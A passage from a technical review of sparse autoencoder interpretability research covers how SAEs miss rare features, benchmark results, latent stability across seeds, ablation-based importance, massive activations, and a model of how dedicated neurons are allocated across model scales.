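|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number on each sample. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the input from only the first part of its dictionary.

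The TopK SAE recovered nearly all features when frequencies were equal, but fewer when they were unequal. The other three types recovered slightly more features when frequencies were unequal, probably because the most common features stood out. With unequal frequencies, all four found almost only high-frequency features, although the Matryoshka SAE found some medium-frequency features in place of a few of the most frequent.

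The SAEs had as many latents as there were features, so a shortage of latents cannot explain why they missed the rare features. Learning those features would also do little to reduce reconstruction error. If the TopK SAE recovered exactly the most frequent 43% of features, those would account for almost 99% of all activations. The four SAEs each explained about 71% of the variance, although they recovered very different numbers of features.

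Interference is high under these conditions. The earlier formula for random directions gives an interference variance of E/d, which is 0.2 here, compared with 0.024 in the 512-dimensional example. The variance is 0.044 in the standard configuration of *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active per sample.

SynthSAEBench sets feature frequencies by a power law with a = 0.5, rescaled to run from 40% down to 0.05%. The rescaled frequencies can't follow the power law exactly, because they span a factor of 800, while the power law alone would span a factor of 128 over 16,384 ranks. Some features form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. The benchmark raises the sampling probabilities of the specific features so that they still occur about as often as intended.

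The benchmark's recommended SAE size is 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 score of about 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most frequent features scored 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to detect common features better than the SAEs did.

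These scores are averages over latents, so they don't show how recovery changes with frequency. The benchmark also contains no features as rare as those missing from the Claude SAEs. Its rarest features are meant to be active on one sample in 2,000, or about 100,000 of the standard 200 million training samples.

Features that tend to occur together cause a separate problem. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a training method that provably recovers features if they don't co-occur too often. In its experiments, recovery fell sharply near the predicted limit on co-occurrence. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested 200 SAEs on synthetic features, some nested within others. None recovered the full dictionary, although all reconstructed the data almost perfectly. They typically activated about ten times as many latents as there were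 active features.

A readable explanation is also not enough to show that an SAE has found a feature. On language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose directions or firing patterns they kept random or close to random. The ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 for automated interpretability and the constrained ones 0.87. The same concern applies to the Claude experiment, which also relied on automated explanations. But there is no obvious reason for random latents to appear for common concepts and disappear for rare ones, so the relation with frequency is better evidence than any single explanation.

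### Helping an SAE learn rare features

Rare features train slowly in SAEs, as they do in toy networks. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that for an isolated feature with frequency p, the average update to its direction is proportional to p. With 16,384 features and a = 1, plain gradient descent takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn the slowest direction as the fastest. Under Adam, which is used to train many SAEs, the corresponding lower bound is 128 times in an idealised case.

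BeFOND rescales each update by an estimate of how often the latents are active. Under idealised conditions, this means the dictionary learns rare and common features equally fast. BeFOND has no encoder and instead computes the active latents in several steps, in which latents that have already explained part of the input suppress others with overlapping directions.

Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on SynthSAEBench with one latent for every feature. It had the best F1 score on the rarest quarter of features, ahead of BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rescaled updates, because BeFOND also finds the active latents differently. In further tests, the full method recovered features better and with fewer updates than versions with ordinary gradients.

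On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND trained on about 6 million tokens matched Gemma Scope SAEs trained on 8 billion at detecting concepts with a single latent. We can infer little from this about very rare features, because a concept that occurs on one token in 12 million would occur only 0.5 times on average in 6 million tokens. Rescaling can make better use of each occurrence, but the SAE still needs training data in which the feature occurs.

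According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the method in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* divides latents into groups with different target frequencies and adjusts their biases until each group fires at its target rate. Groups with low targets reserve part of the dictionary for rare features. The method sets rates for groups, whereas Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAE sets them for single latents.

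### Whether rare latents reappear

When the true features are unknown, researchers can train several SAEs from different random seeds and check which latents reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. They counted two latents as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most reappeared in nearly all of them or in almost none.

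Latents that reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that reappeared in at least 95%. Many of the unstable latents responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

Unstable latents don't necessarily come from noise. Their directions differed between SAEs but together covered much the same subspace, so the SAEs may have found the same region of activation space and divided it differently. When Gerasimov and colleagues ran a synthetic test with real features confined to a small subspace, the SAEs likewise recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

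Frequency is still a poor guide to which individual latents will reappear. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this on the small language model Pythia-70m in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one. Guessing scores 0.5. Frequency alone scored 0.610, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary scored 0.816, and six statistics together scored 0.869. On GPT-2, frequency did no better than guessing.

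This is evidence against Song and colleagues' suggestion that frequency and consistency are strongly linked, but only for fairly common latents. Lim and colleagues excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. Their Pythia-70m SAEs had 8,192 latents with 64 active at a time, so the average latent fired on 0.8% of tokens. Neither they nor Gerasimov and colleagues tested dictionaries large enough to have many latents for features as rare as one in a million.

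Training length had a large effect on stability. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues could label as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. A rare latent that does not reappear may therefore not have been trained long enough.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the latents that reappeared most often across seeds. After brief further training, the new SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Because the latents that reappeared least were rarer on average, selecting latents this way probably removes some rare features the original SAEs had found.

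## Which features matter most to the loss, and which get their own neurons

Researchers measure how much a model's predictions depend on a latent by removing it and checking how much worse the model predicts the next token. How often the latent fires, or whether an SAE finds it at all, does not measure this dependence. Other researchers look for features that have a neuron to themselves, which should be the most valuable ones if real models behave like the toy networks.

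### Measuring importance by removal

To ablate a latent, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, with that latent set to zero. They then run the remaining layers and record the change in next-token loss. Averaging this change over all tokens includes tokens where the latent is inactive and removing it has no effect, so the average measures importance times frequency, I_i p_i, rather than importance alone.

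Suppose one latent fires on one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss by 1 each time. Its average effect over all tokens is 0.0001. Another fires on half of all tokens and lowers the loss by 0.001 each time, for an average of 0.0005. The second ranks higher by average effect, although it lowers the loss by a thousandth as much each time it fires. Dividing a latent's average effect by its firing frequency gives its effect per firing.

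Exact ablation needs a separate run for every latent. A gradient approximation estimates all the effects from one forward and one backward pass. If latent j has strength z_j and direction d_j, removing it changes the activation vector by −z_j d_j, so the loss changes by roughly

ΔL ≈ −z_j q_j, with q_j = d_j · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The estimate is exact if the loss is linear in the activations. It is least reliable for strong latents, because removing one is a large step.

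A latent's average activity is a poor substitute for its effect on the loss. The average of z_j q_j over tokens is the product of the two averages plus the covariance of z_j and q_j. The product depends on how much the latent fires overall, and the covariance depends on whether it fires where the loss is sensitive to it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) derives a covariance term of this kind, which can have either sign, and finds that it was larger than the mean-activation term in a substantial share of the cases tested.

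### Training a dictionary on the output

An ordinary SAE uses its latents to represent whatever varies most in the activations, even if that variation hardly affects the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve the output instead. They replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and, keeping the model fixed, trained the SAE to minimise the difference between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the replacement. A second version also penalised differences in the activations of later layers, to discourage reconstructions that produce the same output through different computations.

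The main experiments used GPT-2 small and SAEs with 46,080 latents. The table compares three SAEs at the same layer that harm the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Training | Active latents per token | Alive latents | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

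With the same number of active latents, each end-to-end version increased the loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAEs did. Enlarging the dictionary or doubling the training data did not noticeably improve the ordinary SAEs.

Dividing active latents by alive latents gives an average firing frequency of about 0.27% for the ordinary SAE, 0.13% for the end-to-end SAE and 0.25% for the version that includes later layers. Selecting latents for their effect on the output therefore did not favour more frequent ones on average, though these averages give little information about the most and least frequent latents.

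The end-to-end SAE learned quite different latents from different random seeds, so many dictionaries can preserve the output about equally well. The version that includes later layers learned much more consistent latents. Some closely matched the ordinary SAE's latents, while another group pointed in very different directions. Braun and colleagues also found a direction that had little effect on the output, which the ordinary SAE reproduced faithfully and the version with later layers did not.

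*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that full end-to-end training may be unnecessary, because briefly fine-tuning an ordinarily trained SAE on both reconstruction and output gave slightly larger gains. This suggests that ordinary SAEs already contain most of what the output depends on. However, fine-tuning can change the latents' directions as well as their strengths, so the original latents may not have been the right ones.

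### How unevenly effects are spread over latents

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ablated latents in TopK SAEs trained on ten language models. In each model, a group of about 1% of the alive latents accounted for 2 to 66 times its proportional share of the total ablation effect. In GPT-2, removing a single latent could raise perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 17%.

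Much of the extreme inequality of importance in these figures comes from the SAEs. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents did not reappear in an SAE trained from another seed. Among 50 latents chosen at random, only 19 to 27 would have failed to reappear.

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to massive activations, which are huge values in a few dimensions at certain tokens. These activations cause a single direction to account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction from one latent that points along it, or from several that point partly along it and whose components in other directions cancel. If one of these several latents is removed, the remaining components no longer cancel, and a large error appears in unrelated directions.

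To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways component of each top latent and left the dominant direction intact. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent. A large ablation effect can therefore result from how an SAE divides a direction rather than from the importance of any feature.

They then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents reappeared across seeds. The top ten reappeared 1.4 to 2.0 times as often as latents in general. Some latents still seem to matter much more than others once the artefact is gone, but the 2-to-66-fold range doesn't measure how much more.

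None of these results shows how a latent's effect depends on its frequency. A useful test would be to plot effect per occurrence against frequency for every latent in a dictionary, after correcting for massive activations. If the effect per occurrence were the same at all frequencies, total value would fall with rank at the same rate as frequency, so g would equal a. If rare latents mattered more each time they fired, total value would fall more slowly. The very rare latents in the 2023 one-layer replication are poor evidence because nearly all of them shared one encoder direction.

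### Neurons that affect rare tokens

Some studies look at the frequency of the token the model has to predict. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, fixed final-layer neurons at their mean activations, one at a time, and measured the absolute change in loss on rare tokens. Ranked by the size of this effect, the neurons fell into three groups. The top 1.7% had larger effects than a power law fitted to the middle group would give, and effects among the last 87.4% fell much faster than a power law. The excess at the top developed gradually during training.

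In *Distributed Specialization* (2025), the same three researchers found this excess only for rare tokens, while the effects for common tokens fell smoothly. In *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), Jing Liu reports an exponent of 1.84 ± 0.12 for common tokens, but defines rare tokens differently in the main text (below the median frequency) and the appendix (fewer than 100 occurrences).

A vocabulary contains far more rare tokens than these layers have influential neurons, so each of these neurons presumably affects many rare tokens. This can be consistent with the idea that rare features share neurons, because "the next token is probably an unusual one" can be a common feature even though every unusual token is rare. A neuron that raises or lowers the probability of all such tokens together would be active often.

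The exponent of 1.84 describes neurons, which may each carry several features, so it is not an estimate of g. The measurements also use absolute changes, so a neuron that helps on half the tokens and hurts equally on the rest ranks high despite having no net benefit.

### Looking for dedicated neurons

In the toy networks that computed absolute values, the most important features tended to get dedicated neurons. But a feature can be represented well without its own neuron. The toy networks of Liu, Liu and Gore strongly represented about d²/2 features, while a standard transformer layer has only about 4d neurons.

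Researchers can look for dedicated neurons with sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a known feature from only a few neurons, or just one. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues applied it to language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). In early layers, many features needed combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the context. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts that fired on the same inputs.

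In the one-layer replication, excluding the very rare latents, about 4% of latents had more than 35% of their squared decoder weight on a single neuron. Another 4% had their weight concentrated on about ten neurons, and the remaining 92% had it spread more widely.

The 4% is not a count of dedicated neurons, because the 35% threshold is low and a latent can lie mostly along one neuron that also serves other latents. The layer's 2,048 neurons also fed into only 512 dimensions, so three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the rest of the model. Part of each decoder direction lies in those dimensions, and leaving that part out of the calculation might change the share of single-neuron latents.

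### Neurons that recur across models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, by Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, extends the comparison to models from different families and of very different sizes. They ran the same 10 million tokens through two language models and correlated the activations of each neuron in one with those of each neuron in the other. They call two neurons "Rosetta Neurons" if each correlates more strongly with the other than with any other neuron in the other's model.

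The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. They had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and 40,000 to 2 million neurons. For vision, Dravid and colleagues matched image generators with image-recognition models on 50,000 generated images.

In both settings, the number of matches grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with fifty times as many neurons has about ten times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls to about a fifth of what it was. The trend held when a neuron had to match in three model families, and when two neurons only had to be among each other's few closest counterparts to match.

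Two controls show that the matching rule does not produce the trend by itself. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow consistently with network size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the positions in one model's activations, so that they no longer lined up with the other model's activations on the same input, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

Larger models also had more selective matched neurons. In language models, a neuron was selective if its output weights strongly favoured a small set of tokens. Average selectivity rose with model size for matched neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 but stayed near zero for unmatched neurons. For vision models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. The share of matched neurons that passed this test rose with model size,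 while the share of unmatched neurons fell. In a separate test of its explanations, GPT-5.4 was 79% accurate at identifying which new images would activate a neuron, compared with 50% for guessing.

In larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, the matched neurons also shifted towards code and mathematics, while random unmatched neurons showed no consistent shift. Dravid and colleagues measured this by collecting the 20 passages that activated each neuron most, then comparing each text category's share of those passages with its share of all tokens. All the Pythia models trained on the same data, so more exposure to code cannot explain the change in Pythia.

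This would make sense if larger models had room to give neurons to less valuable features. It is only indirect evidence about rare features, because code made up 12% of the tokens, and a feature found only in code can still be more common than many features of ordinary prose. Mathematics made up 3%, all from one dataset.

A matched neuron can be very selective. Dravid and colleagues used one in Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages, and it reached an F1 score of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. The researchers chose the matched neuron for its strong response to JavaScript, so it is an example of a dedicated neuron, not a typical match. JavaScript is also fairly common in this collection, at about 6% of the tokens.

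### A model of how neurons are allocated

To explain the growth, Dravid and colleagues assume that features compete for a limited amount of clean neuron capacity. The feature at rank r has total value w_r ∝ r^(−g), which includes its frequency and importance. Its isolation, s_r, is the variance it contributes to its best neuron divided by the rest of that neuron's variance, which comes from other features and a fixed amount of noise. If s_r is above 1, the feature explains more than half of the neuron's variance, so the neuron is dedicated to it and can't also be dedicated to another feature.

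The benefit of isolation can be calculated by treating the neuron as a noisy measurement of the feature. Suppose the feature's value is Gaussian with variance 1 and the measurement noise has variance 1/s_r. Reading the neuron reduces the feature's variance to 1/(1 + s_r), which lowers uncertainty about the feature by ½ log(1 + s_r). Because the logarithm grows more slowly as s_r increases, the first units of isolation help most.

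The budget comes from the total variance. A feature's isolation can't exceed the variance it contributes to its best neuron divided by the noise. If N neurons have a total variance proportional to N, the isolation of all features adds up to at most κN, where κ is a constant. The network's problem is then to

maximise Σ_r w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ_r s_r ≤ κN

At the best allocation, a little more isolation is worth equally much for every feature that has any. This is the same condition of equal marginal returns that Scherlis and colleagues used for dimensions. Here it means that w_r/(1 + s_r) is constant, so

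s_r = (r_0/r)^g − 1 for r < r_0, and s_r = 0 beyond r_0

where r_0 is the cutoff rank. Replacing the sum over ranks with an integral gives, for g above 1 and a large network,

κN ≈ r_0^g / (g − 1)

The cutoff rank therefore grows as N^(1/g). The number of features with isolation above a fixed threshold τ is r_0 (1 + τ)^(−1/g), which also grows as N^(1/g). If this number equals the number of matches, exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 imply g between 2 and about 1.4.

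The model also accounts for the rising selectivity. As N grows, features already inside the cutoff become more isolated, and the average isolation of features with dedicated neurons grows as N^(1−1/g). The measurements match the predicted direction but don't test the predicted rate, because neither selectivity score measures isolation.

Frequency matters less here than in the toy networks because it only affects a feature's total value. The model measures interference by its variance, whether or not the features are ever active together, so it omits the main reason rare features can share neurons with little added loss.

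### How secure is the inferred exponent?

Each growth curve uses data from only three to six model sizes, so R² values around 0.99 are weak evidence for a power law. The power law in importance is also an assumption. Dravid and colleagues recovered the predicted growth in simulations, but they had given the simulated neurons the isolation values from their formula. The simulations therefore test whether matching can detect such a pattern, not whether trained networks have one.

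The inferred g also depends on the formula assumed for the benefit of isolation. Under squared error, which the toy networks in earlier sections minimise, the benefit would be proportional to the reduction in variance, 1 − 1/(1 + s_r), rather than logarithmic. The same calculation then gives 1 + s_r = (r_0/r)^(g/2). For g above 2, the cutoff rank grows as N^(2/g), and the measured exponents imply a g between about 2.9 and 4.

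The budget has an even larger effect. It limits the total variance of all neurons but not the variance of any one neuron. At g = 2, the formula gives the most valuable feature about 60% of the total isolation in a large network, and its neuron would need about 60% of the variance of all neurons combined. If each feature's isolation has a fixed maximum, then once the top features reach it, any additional budget goes to features further down the ranking. The number of dedicated neurons then grows in proportion to N, whatever the value of g.

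| Benefit of isolation | Limit per feature | Growth of dedicated neurons | g implied by exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | none | N^(1/g) | 1.4 to 2 |
| Reduction in squared error | none | N^(2/g), for g above 2 | 2.9 to 4 |
| Logarithmic | fixed maximum | N | none, since growth is linear |

The correlations between matched neurons could provide a more direct test. In the model, if a feature has isolation s in both networks, its two neurons have a correlation of ρ = s/(1 + s), so 1/(1 − ρ) = 1 + s. This quantity should fall as r^(−g), where r is the match's rank by correlation. A single pair of models would then give an estimate of g to compare with the one from growth across sizes. A fixed maximum on isolation would flatten the top of the curve.

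Matching is an imperfect test of whether a feature has a dedicated neuron. By the same formula, an isolation above 1 in both models means a correlation above 0.5, but the matching rule has no minimum correlation, so some matches may be weaker than the theory requires. Two neurons can also match because both respond to the same mixture of features, which is plausible when the features often occur together. Matching also fails to count a feature that has a dedicated neuron in one model if the other model spreads it over several neurons.

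Slower growth in matches could have causes other than competition for neurons. The Pythia models all trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger ones had less data per neuron and may have learned their rarer features less reliably. Larger models might also split features into narrower ones in different ways, leaving fewer exact counterparts. Either effect could make the number of matches grow more slowly than the number of dedicated neurons.

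In the vision model family DINOv3, the number of matches did not rise steadily with model size, although it did in its predecessor, DINOv2. Dravid and colleagues suspect that the cause is the extra constraints DINOv3's training places on intermediate layers. If they are right, the training objective can change how the number of matches grows, so the exponent does not depend only on the features in the data.
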